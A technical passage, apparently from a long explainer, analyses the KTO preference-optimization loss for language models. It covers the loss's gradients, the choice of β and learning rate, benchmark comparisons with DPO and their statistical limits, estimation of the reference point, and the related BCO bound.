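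where d(y) is −1 for a desirable answer and +1 for an undesirable one. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. Training steps against the gradient, so it moves in that direction for desirable answers and in the opposite direction for undesirable ones. The label has no other effect if the weights are equal. Everything between d(y) and the last factor is a positive number that sets the strength of the push.

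In the example above, the desirable answer at 5 nats has a strength of 0.1 × 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.024. The answer at −30 nats has a strength of about 0.004. Its loss is much higher, close to the maximum, but it pushes the model less than a sixth as hard.

DPO does the opposite. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(βz), where z is now the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The gradient of this loss with respect to z has magnitude β(1 − σ(βz)). The table compares this formula with KTO's for β = 0.1 and weights of 1.

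| z (nats) | KTO loss, desirable answer | Strength of push, KTO | Strength of push, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.096 |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

DPO and KTO both have small gradients on examples that the model has already learned. DPO's gradient is largest on the pairs the model gets most wrong, while KTO's is close to zero on such examples. This is because KTO uses an S-shaped curve from prospect theory, which flattens for large losses. The small gradient can help when an example is mislabeled, but it also means the model may never learn a correctly labeled example that it gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO could underfit complicated data for this reason.

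*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) suggests that this kind of saturation may have caused KTO's performance to decline in its experiments. Its hypothesis, which fits the formula, is that updates on early batches can make the answers in later batches less likely. By the time training reaches a good answer late in an epoch (one pass through the data), the answer's implied reward may be so far below the reference point that the update is too weak to raise it again. Losses built on log σ would avoid this because they saturate on only one side.

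### What β controls

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as the degree of risk aversion. An even chance of 40 nats or nothing is worth 20 nats on average. With β at 0.01, someone who values nats according to the KTO curve would accept a certain 19.8 nats in place of this gamble, which is almost risk-neutral. With β at 0.1 they would accept 10.5, and with β at 0.5 only 2.2. For losses, the same curve makes them equally risk-seeking. The median 1992 curve, without probability weighting, gives 18.2 nats, and the proportion of the prize is the same at any stakes. With KTO's default β of 0.1, the proportion rises from about a quarter for a 40-nat prize to almost half (1.98 nats) for a 4-nat prize. The KTO curve's risk aversion therefore depends on both β and how far training moves the implied rewards.

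During training, β is easier to understand as setting the width of the region around the reference point in which examples still count. An example's push on the model is strongest at the reference point, where it is β/4, and falls to half of that about 1.76/β nats away. When β is 0.1, that distance is 17.6 nats. A long answer can cover it quickly, because its implied reward is the sum of the changes in log-probability over all its tokens. If training makes every token in a 300-token answer 6 per cent more likely, the answer gains 17.5 nats.

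Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a β of 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have been through SFT, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models trained with KTO directly. They recommend a lower β and more epochs if the model underfits.

They also tested three values on Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, training it for one epoch on the UltraFeedback dataset. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

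| β | Push at the reference point | Distance at which it halves (nats) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 176 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 17.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 |

No value is best on every benchmark. The default has the highest average, 48.9, but 0.01 is close behind at 48.6. The only large difference is on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, where the score drops by 8.5 points between 0.1 and 0.5. Even that drop is somewhat uncertain. The paper's GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions, and each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap between 30.9 and 33.2 is about four problems.

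When β is very small, KTO trained only on desirable examples turns into SFT. Almost every example then falls in the steep middle of the sigmoid, where its gradient weight is β/4 regardless of the implied reward, so the gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. On GSM8K, SFT scored 1.0, KTO with β = 0.01 scored 1.5, and KTO with β = 0.1 scored 12.5. On BBH, the scores in the same order were 33.2, 33.4 and 29.5. They attribute the similarity to a small β tying the policy less tightly to the reference model.

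### Turning feedback into labels

Some feedback already comes in KTO's format. Ethayarajh's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* gives the example of a company that marks a customer conversation as desirable if it led to a sale and undesirable if it didn't. A program can also supply the labels. *Step-KTO* (2025) describes a version of KTO for training models to solve mathematical problems, which labels a solution by checking whether its final answer matches the correct one.

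Most public datasets for academic research contain preference pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. TRL does the same automatically when it receives pairs. The two examples are then no longer linked and can end up in different batches.

Converting preference pairs into separate labels discards the comparison and adds a judgement that nobody made, since a person who prefers one answer to another hasn't said that the first is good or that the second is bad. If a dataset pairs a very toxic answer with a mildly toxic one, the conversion labels the mildly toxic answer desirable, and KTO makes the model more likely to produce it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call it naive to assume that preferred answers are desirable and rejected ones undesirable, and they expect a more careful conversion to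 do better. For some experiments they kept only one answer per prompt, which removes the pairing entirely but leaves less data.

Because KTO labels answers separately, its loss can also differ between cases where the DPO loss is the same. In the earlier DPO example, changes of +5 nats for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one gave the same loss as changes of −5 and −15. With β at 0.1 and, for simplicity, z₀ at 0, KTO's losses on the two answers add up to 0.76 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. In the second case, the loss on the preferred answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.62 because the model has become less likely to produce an answer labeled desirable.

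Ratings must be split at a threshold, with answers above it counted as desirable and those below it as undesirable. Developers can give more weight to scores farther from the threshold. On a five-star scale with the threshold at three, a five-star answer could count twice as much as a four-star one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this approach as the simplest option and leave losses designed specifically for scores to future work.

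### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, because the implied reward minus the reference point tends to be small. They consider 5 × 10⁻⁶ a good default.

Another reason may be that KTO's gradients are smaller. At the start of training, DPO weights each answer's gradient by β/2, while KTO weights it by β/4. A batch of 32 pairs also contains twice as many answers as a batch of 32 KTO examples. The average KTO gradient is therefore a quarter of DPO's, and plain gradient descent would need four times the learning rate to take the same step. This can be at most part of the explanation, because developers usually train with optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and so cancel most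 of a constant factor.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO in their published experiments. If their later advice on learning rates is right, those comparisons may have understated KTO's performance.

Other developers have been more cautious. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of no more than 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1, and less when β is lower. *GAW-PO* (2026) adopts that limit because it says higher rates degrade training, and uses twice that rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶, for DPO. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both methods, with β at 0.5 for KTO and 0.2 for DPO. These settings don't test the rule, but the two papers' DPO rates differ by a factor of 40, so defining KTO's rate as a multiple of DPO's does little to narrow the choice. Hugging Face advises staying between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ even with a small dataset, and training for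 more epochs if the model hasn't learned enough.

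## How well do human-aware losses and KTO perform?

Before designing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses (HALOs) have any practical advantage. They compared two losses they classed as HALOs, DPO and a simplified form of PPO, with two they didn't, SLiC and conditional supervised fine-tuning (CSFT). They then compared KTO with DPO. All these experiments used models released in 2023, which are far weaker than current ones.

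### Two HALOs against two other losses

In the first experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public datasets of human preferences: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. They used the same batch size, optimiser and other shared settings for every loss.

To score a trained model, the researchers showed GPT-4 a prompt with two answers, one from the model and one from the dataset, and asked which was better in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The dataset answer was the kind that a model learns to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It was decent but not always the best available, so a good model could win more than half the time.

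DPO and offline PPO matched or beat SLiC and CSFT at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two largest models, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. Only those two models, when trained with a HALO, won at least half of their comparisons. At 7 billion parameters and below, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so the choice of loss made little difference.

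Comparing two HALOs with two other losses can't establish much about HALOs as a class. If being a HALO made no difference and the four losses finished in random order, the two HALOs would still take the top two places one time in six. Testing more models doesn't help, because the comparison still covers only the same four losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that nobody can call HALOs categorically better, and limit their claim to existing methods.

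SLiC and CSFT also both train the model to imitate answers, CSFT throughout and SLiC through its fine-tuning term. The original SLiC method samples the answers for this term from the reference model, but sampling is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used the SFT data instead. Imitation or this shortcut could explain the results just as well as the HALO definition does.

Results added later weaken the case for human-aware losses (HALOs) as a class. ORPO, which uses preference pairs but no reference model, isn't a HALO, yet it averaged 35.7 over six benchmarks, against 36.1 for DPO, which is one. A version of KTO without the reference model isn't a HALO either, and it averaged 38.8.

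### Offline PPO with dummy rewards

Offline PPO trains on the fixed answers in the dataset instead of fresh samples. It replaces standard PPO's reward model with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that offline PPO performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it was clearly worse.

The researchers were surprised by how well offline PPO performed, because RLHF research had put so much effort into learning accurate rewards. But four of the seven models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and DPO improved those only slightly, so any loss that left the fine-tuned model roughly unchanged would have matched it there. Among the three larger models, offline PPO matched DPO on two and did worse on the largest.

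PPO needed several changes to train stably on fixed data. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference model frozen and widened the clipping limits on the probability ratio from the usual 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.25 and 4, so that the policy could move further from this starting point. They also moved the estimate of future reward into a separate small network so that errors in the estimate wouldn't disturb the policy. PPO was still sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable.

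The wider limits make PPO-clip less like prospect theory. For a good token with an advantage of 1, an upper limit of 4 lets an improvement add up to 3 to the objective, instead of 0.2, while a change in the wrong direction still can't subtract more than 1. The PPO variant in this experiment was therefore more sensitive to large gains than to large losses on good tokens, which is the opposite of loss aversion. For bad tokens the usual asymmetry remains, since an improvement adds at most 0.75 and the possible harm has no limit.

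Offline PPO also had a KL penalty, and the proof that PPO-clip is a HALO doesn't cover that penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues originally excluded SLiC from the HALOs only because of its extra fine-tuning term. By the same standard, the PPO variant they ran may not have been a HALO either.

### KTO against DPO at different scales

The results with dummy rewards suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough with the right loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues split up the preference pairs and tested KTO on the same seven models and three datasets. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size, which is useful for developers who have no preference pairs.

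KTO had a clearer advantage when training skipped SFT. It beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant for Llama-7B and Llama-30B (p < 0.01, after correcting for multiple comparisons). On Llama-13B and Llama-30B, KTO alone was about as good as SFT followed by KTO. No other method tested did about as well without SFT as with it.

Part of DPO's problem was length. Without SFT, models trained with DPO tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while those trained with KTO gave answers about as long as the SFT model's. The instructions to GPT-4 mentioned conciseness, so rambling lowers the win rate, as does poor content. Running SFT first didn't always prevent rambling. In one published sample, a user asks Llama-30B for series similar to *Breaking Bad*. After SFT and KTO, the model recommends three. After SFT and DPO, it gives an answer with the titles blanked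 out by asterisks, then invents several more user questions and answers them.

The error bars in these experiments don't account for variation between training runs. Contextual AI, where several of the paper's authors worked, released the models as a collection called Archangel, which it described as 56 models covering seven sizes and eight methods. That is one model for each combination, so the error bars reflect only the limited number of answers that GPT-4 judged. Training the same model again with the data in a different order might also change its win rate, and a single run can't show by how much.

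### Human judges and GPT-4

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant alone. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against the dataset's own answers, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 52.5 ± 3.7 | – |
| Mistral-7B + DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 62.1 ± 5.7 |
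| Mistral-7B + KTO | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 72.9 ± 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B + KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (official version) | 62.1 ± 3.1 | – |

The human comparison started with 256 prompts from the OpenAssistant test set. Workers from an annotation service chose the more appropriate answer to each. Excluding questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, left 214 comparisons for each method.

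KTO's lead of 10.8 points over DPO with human judges is significant at the 5 per cent level. A rough 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from 2 to 20 points, so the true advantage could be large or quite small. With GPT-4 as judge, the lead was 5.2 points, which isn't significant. No judge compared an answer from KTO side by side with one from DPO, which would have tested the difference more directly.

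The human results matter because GPT-4 was an imperfect substitute for people. Its choice matched the human one in 68.7 per cent of cases for KTO and 65.9 per cent for DPO. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since both GPT-4 and people usually preferred the trained model. If they had chosen independently at the overall rates in the table, they would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time for KTO and 52 per cent for DPO. Most of the paper's other win-rate comparisons rely on GPT-4 alone.

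In the other runs, KTO's data came from preference pairs, so the model was still trained on a better and a worse answer to each prompt, even if not together. For the row with one answer per prompt, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed that information, along with 72 per cent of the training data, and the win rate fell by only 2.1 points. They point out that this model still outperformed both DPO and the official Mistral-7B-Instruct, but its leads of 3.1 and 1.0 points are within the margin of error. They also tested KTO on Llama-7B after discarding up to 90 per cent of the desirable answers, and it still outperformed DPO.

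On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to open-ended requests, the KTO version of Mistral-7B did better than the DPO version at every sampling temperature they tried. (The temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

### The Zephyr comparison

KTO's largest reported gains over DPO come from training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose feedback comes from an AI model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also used this set-up to compare values of β. TyDi QA tests whether a model can answer questions in several languages from a given passage.

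| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | ORPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDi QA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

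KTO scores well above DPO on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2). The two score about the same on general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). KTO trails DPO by 5.3 points on TyDi QA. The table in the February 2024 version did not include that benchmark, and KTO led on all four it did show. When KTO is trained on half the data, with one answer per prompt, its average score drops by only 0.2 points and it no longer trails DPO on TyDi QA.

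GSM8K accounts for more than half of KTO's lead in the average, so the precision of its scores matters. All nine GSM8K scores in the paper's full version of this table are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the models were tested on 200 questions instead of the full set of 1,319. Scores from the full set, rounded to one decimal place, would end in 0 or 5 about one time in five, so all nine would do so by chance about once in two million tries.

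The authors' code doesn't confirm this. Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the guide to the original code, explains how to have GPT-4 judge 512 sampled answers but doesn't describe a GSM8K test. *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the guide to the revised code, shows how to run GSM8K with a standard evaluation package and sets no limit on the number of questions.

*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. It shares two authors with the KTO paper, Niklas Muennighoff and Douwe Kiela, and uses the same benchmarks with the same number of worked examples in the prompts. Its GSM8K scores are also multiples of half a point. Muennighoff and colleagues say they largely followed the evaluation setup of Tülu, an instruction-tuning project. The Tülu paper, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), reports testing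 on 200 randomly chosen GSM8K questions to save time and getting results similar to those from the full set.

With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between KTO and DPO is about 5 points, or somewhat less if both models answered the same questions. KTO's lead of 13.5 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of questions, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 23 points. The lead also depends on the settings. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, KTO scored 45.0, and a lead of 5 points over DPO would be within the margin of error.

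These figures account only for the choice of questions and the randomness from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7. As with Archangel, Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Muennighoff and colleagues give a rough idea of how much GSM8K scores can vary for incidental reasons. They trained four models that differed only in the data for a separate task, turning texts into vectors for search, and the GSM8K scores ranged from 46.5 to 50.5.

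DPO may also have been a weak baseline in this comparison. It raised the average by only 0.2 points over SFT and lowered the BBH score by 2.2. Both losses used the learning rate from the original DPO paper, which may not have suited either of them. The table therefore doesn't show how they would compare if each were tuned separately.

### The same benchmarks on other models

Muennighoff and colleagues also applied KTO to their GritLM models, which generate text as well as vectors for search. The smaller model, like Zephyr, is based on Mistral-7B. There is no DPO version to compare, but the scores before and after KTO show how far the pattern in the Zephyr results extends to other models.

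| Benchmark | GritLM 7B | GritLM 7B + KTO | GritLM 8x7B | GritLM 8x7B + KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.6 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 57.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 79.5 |
| BBH | 54.8 | 55.4 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| TyDi QA | 55.4 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval | 32.8 | 31.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaEval (first version) | 74.8 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 95.3 |
| Average | 55.5 | 57.4 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Only the gain on AlpacaEval is consistent, at 11 to 12 points for both models. KTO didn't change the smaller model's GSM8K score but raised the larger one's by 18 points, far more than chance would explain on 200 questions. Zephyr started with a much lower mathematics score than the smaller GritLM, so it may have had more room to improve. The 13.5-point lead on Zephyr is a poor guide to KTO's effect on mathematics in general.

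The larger GritLM lost 26.8 points on TyDi QA, and Zephyr lost 5.1 when trained with KTO on both answers. TyDi QA scores an answer by how closely its words match a short reference answer. A model that learns to write fuller replies, which AlpacaEval judges tend to like, can therefore lose points even if it understands the passage just as well. That may explain the drops, though the smaller GritLM improved on AlpacaEval and lost nothing on TyDi QA.

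### Tests by other researchers

KTO has since become a common baseline in papers that propose new losses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method, EXPO, outperformed both KTO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, adjusts for answer length and adds a margin. EXPO did better even though KTO and SimPO have extra settings that developers can tune. However, researchers usually know best how to tune the method they propose, which may have favored EXPO, and this result doesn't settle how KTO compares with DPO.

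*Explicit Preference Optimization* also criticises KTO for holding the reference point constant within each update. The updates therefore don't follow the exact gradient of the loss, which could in principle keep training from converging. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this approach because they found it made training much more stable.

The learning rate makes independent comparisons of KTO and DPO harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains both at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. It also uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model and usually needs a higher learning rate than full training. A poor result for KTO under these conditions could simply mean that the model had learned too little.

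*GAW-PO* tests KTO in a more recent setting, the recipe for DPO training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, with one epoch and batches of 128. KTO needed a lower learning rate than DPO in these experiments, while SimPO needed a higher rate than its official settings specify. The model didn't learn at SimPO's official rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so SimPO ran at twice that rate. A twofold difference in learning rate can evidently determine whether a loss appears to work, and published settings don't transfer reliably from one model to another.

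Choosing among saved copies of the model can reduce this problem. *Decomposing the Delta* trains until the loss stops improving, then selects the best-performing copy from just before that point. This gives slow-learning methods more time and avoids judging a method on its final state if it has started to deteriorate. The Zephyr comparison gave every method exactly one epoch, so it also favored whichever loss learned fastest at the shared learning rate.

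## What does the reference point do, and how well is it estimated?

In the KTO formula, the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the prompt. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with a rough estimate from answers already in the training data.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer. The usual alternative is to sample some answers from the policy and average their implied rewards. But the policy changes with every update, so training would need fresh samples at every step, the slow process that DPO and KTO avoid.

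Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use the following substitute:

1. Take a microbatch, the group of m examples that the model processes together.
2. Pair each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer.
3. Compute the implied reward of each mismatched pair and average the m results.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with 0.
5. Use the result as the reference point for every example in the microbatch, and hold it constant when computing the gradient.

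As a formula, this is

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

Suppose a microbatch has four examples, and the mismatched pairs have implied rewards of −3, 1, −2 and 0.5 nats. Their average is −0.875, which KTO clamps to 0 to get the reference point. If the rewards are instead 4, 1, −2 and 3, the average is 1.5 nats, and all four examples share that as their reference point.

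Scoring the mismatched pairs takes an extra pass through the model. Using each prompt's own answer would avoid this pass, because training scores that answer anyway. But people often choose the answers in a dataset as clear examples of good or bad work, so their implied rewards tend to be unusually high or low. A mismatched answer is less likely to have such an extreme reward.

KTO needs at least two examples per microbatch. With only one, the formula pairs the prompt with its own answer. If that answer's implied reward were positive, the reward would serve as its own reference point, and the answer would stay at the steepest part of the curve no matter how much training had raised the reward.

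### Which way the estimate errs

Borrowed answers tend to make the estimate too low. The true KL divergence is an average that gives extra weight to the answers the policy has made more likely, so it can't be negative. Borrowed answers don't get this extra weight. In the earlier example with two answers, whose implied rewards are 0.47 and −0.92 nats, the KL divergence is 0.19. Picking the two answers equally often gives an average of −0.22, which the estimator replaces with 0.

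Ethayarajh and colleagues give another reason the estimate may be too low. The policy may learn to make an undesirable answer less likely after any prompt, not just its own. Borrowed answers then have negative implied rewards even if the policy has moved far from the reference model.

Replacing negative averages with 0 raises the estimate. For the two microbatches above, the mean rises from 0.31 to 0.75 nats. The replacement also makes the estimate less variable, but it can't supply the information that the borrowed answers lack.

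The value shared across a microbatch is too high for prompts on which the policy has barely changed and too low for those on which it has changed a lot. Small microbatches also make the estimate noisy. In the second example, the average of 1.5 nats has a standard error of about 1.3. All the KTO paper's experiments use an effective batch of 32 examples, but a developer who splits such a batch into microbatches of four gets eight separate reference points, each estimated from four borrowed answers.

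Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to 0 in the common case where SFT has already used the desirable answers and the fine-tuned model serves as the reference. The policy has already learned what is desirable, so KTO mostly spreads probability from undesirable answers over many others. The policy therefore diverges little from the reference model, and the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero anyway. They consider the estimate necessary if training skips SFT or if the SFT data are not part of the KTO data.

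### The appeal to human memory

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the biased estimate partly on psychological grounds. People don't see the policy's full distribution over answers either, and they might judge an answer against the ones they have recently rated, whether or not those answers suit the current prompt. This would be a case of the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People using it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

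The analogy is weak. A microbatch is usually a random selection from the dataset, often with labels from many people, so it doesn't reproduce what any one person rated recently. Under the heuristic, striking examples should also count more, since they are easier to remember, but KTO's estimator uses mismatched pairs to avoid the extreme rewards of clearly good and clearly bad answers. Replacing negative averages with 0 has no psychological counterpart.

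The estimate's biases aren't justified by the fact that people may well have a biased reference point, because the biases are different. A better test would build a reference point from the answers each person had recently rated and check whether it predicted that person's next label. The practical case for the estimator is that it takes little compute.

### Does a rising reference point block crude changes?

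Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an intuition for how the reference point improves learning. If the policy raises the reward of a desirable answer "in a blunt manner", the KL divergence rises too and the policy makes no progress. It therefore has to learn what specifically makes the answer desirable. *Step-KTO*, which applies KTO to individual steps of a mathematical solution, gives a similar reason for its own reference point, which is to stop the model from gaining reward just by moving away from the reference model.

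The reference point cancels any change in reward that all answers share, so the value of the loss stays the same. Suppose training makes every answer in the dataset 10 nats more likely, perhaps because the policy has learned their general format. A desirable answer now has an implied reward of 10, but so do the answers borrowed from other prompts to estimate z₀, so z₀ is also 10. The desirable answer is still at the reference point, and its loss is still 0.5.

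Training follows the gradient, however, and no gradient flows through z₀, so the reference point affects the strength of an example's push but not its direction. In this case the desirable answer still pushes upwards at full strength. If z₀ had stayed at 0, the push would have weakened by about a fifth. The rise in z₀ therefore maintains the upward push and does not block the crude change.

The intuition would hold for a version of KTO that did send a gradient through z₀. The gradient for one example would then be

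$$d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_\theta z_0\Big]$$

A change that raised the answer's log-probability and z₀ by the same amount would not change the loss, because the two terms in the brackets would cancel along that direction. KTO drops the second term to keep training stable, so this cancellation no longer occurs.

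Undesirable examples do more than the reference point to prevent crude changes. If a change makes desirable and undesirable answers more likely by the same amount, the desirable examples push the model further in that direction and the undesirable ones push it back. These effects cancel when the two groups have equal numbers and weights and are equally far from the reference point on the value curve. This holds even if z₀ is always 0.

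Elsewhere in the paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues give z₀ a more modest role, saying it "exists purely to control the loss saturation". The formula supports this description. The table shows how strongly an example affects the model's update, as a percentage of the maximum, with β at its default of 0.1.

| Implied reward (nats) | z₀ = 0 | z₀ = 1.5 | z₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 42 | 37 | 7 |
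| 0 | 100 | 99 | 42 |
| 5 | 94 | 97 | 60 |
| 20 | 42 | 47 | 100 |
| 40 | 7 | 8 | 42 |

Raising the reference point from 0 to 1.5 nats hardly changes the gradient. For an answer at 5 nats, the factor σ(1 − σ) rises only from 0.235 to 0.242. A reference point of 20 nats has a much larger effect. Training then continues on answers that would otherwise count as learned, and answers at −20 nats contribute little.

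The effect of z₀ also depends on β. At β = 0.5, moving z₀ from 0 to 1.5 nats makes the gradient from an answer with an implied reward of 5 nats 1.8 times as large. An accurate estimate of z₀ therefore matters most when β is high or when training moves the implied rewards by tens of nats.

### Training without the reference point or the reference model

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the reference point by fixing z₀ at 0 and retraining Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback. They also tried a version of KTO without a reference model.

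| Benchmark | Standard KTO | z₀ fixed at 0 | No reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.6 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.9 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
| BBH | 52.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| TyDi QA | 31.2 | 29.0 | 36.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Average | 39.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

Fixing z₀ at 0 lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH, and less on the other four benchmarks. The GSM8K test probably used 200 questions, in which case that drop is within the margin of error. The drop across all six benchmarks is weak evidence of a real effect, because the scores come from a single pair of models and one unlucky training run could lower several at once.

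This was a fair test of whether estimating the reference point helps, because Zephyr's SFT data came from UltraChat rather than UltraFeedback, and the authors consider the estimate necessary in such cases. Even without it, KTO averaged 2 points more than DPO and led by 9.5 points on GSM8K, so the reference point can explain only part of KTO's advantage in this comparison.

The experiment also compares zero with the rough estimate, not with the true KL divergence. A run that computed z₀ from answers sampled from the policy would show whether a better estimate helps. It would also help to know the values z₀ took during training, because an estimate of one or two nats would have changed most examples' pushes by only a few per cent. It is hard to see how such a small change could lower the GSM8K score by 4 points.

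The version without a reference model saves memory, because training never has to load a second model. It assumes that the reference model would give every possible answer the same probability. That probability cancels when KTO subtracts the reference point, which leaves

$$r_\theta(x,y) - z_0 = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where H is the entropy, the average of −log π_θ over the policy's own answers. An answer is a gain if the policy finds it more likely than its answers typically are. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the first answer is a gain of 0.28. The KTO paper prints a minus sign in front of the entropy. This must be a slip if H has its usual meaning, because every answer would then count as a loss.

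In the fuller results from Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO, which also does without a reference model, scored 38.5 on TyDi QA, 1.7 points more than this version, and tied with it on HumanEval. These results don't quite support their claim that this version "strictly outperforms" ORPO. Its scores also depended on a weight of 1.75 for desirable examples. With weights of 1.5 and 2, it scored several points lower on GSM8K and BBH, so its reported scores partly reflect a setting that suited these benchmarks.

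### A midpoint as the reference point

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) derives another reference point from DPO, without using prospect theory. Its method, BCO, trains the policy to act as a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. The classifier's score for an answer, s, is β times the answer's implied reward.

The derivation starts from an inequality. For a preferred answer with score s_w and a rejected one with score s_l,

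$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. It has a separate term for each answer, so it can be computed from good-or-bad labels without pairs. Lowering the right side also lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For any a and b,

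$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)} = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma(a+b)} = 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

The first expression is larger by e^(−a) + e^(−b). Setting a = s_w and b = −s_l and taking logarithms gives the inequality. The bound is tight when these two terms are small.

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a number δ from both scores. This doesn't change DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The extra terms become e^(−(s_w − δ)) and e^(s_l − δ). Their product is the same for every δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is halfway between the two scores.

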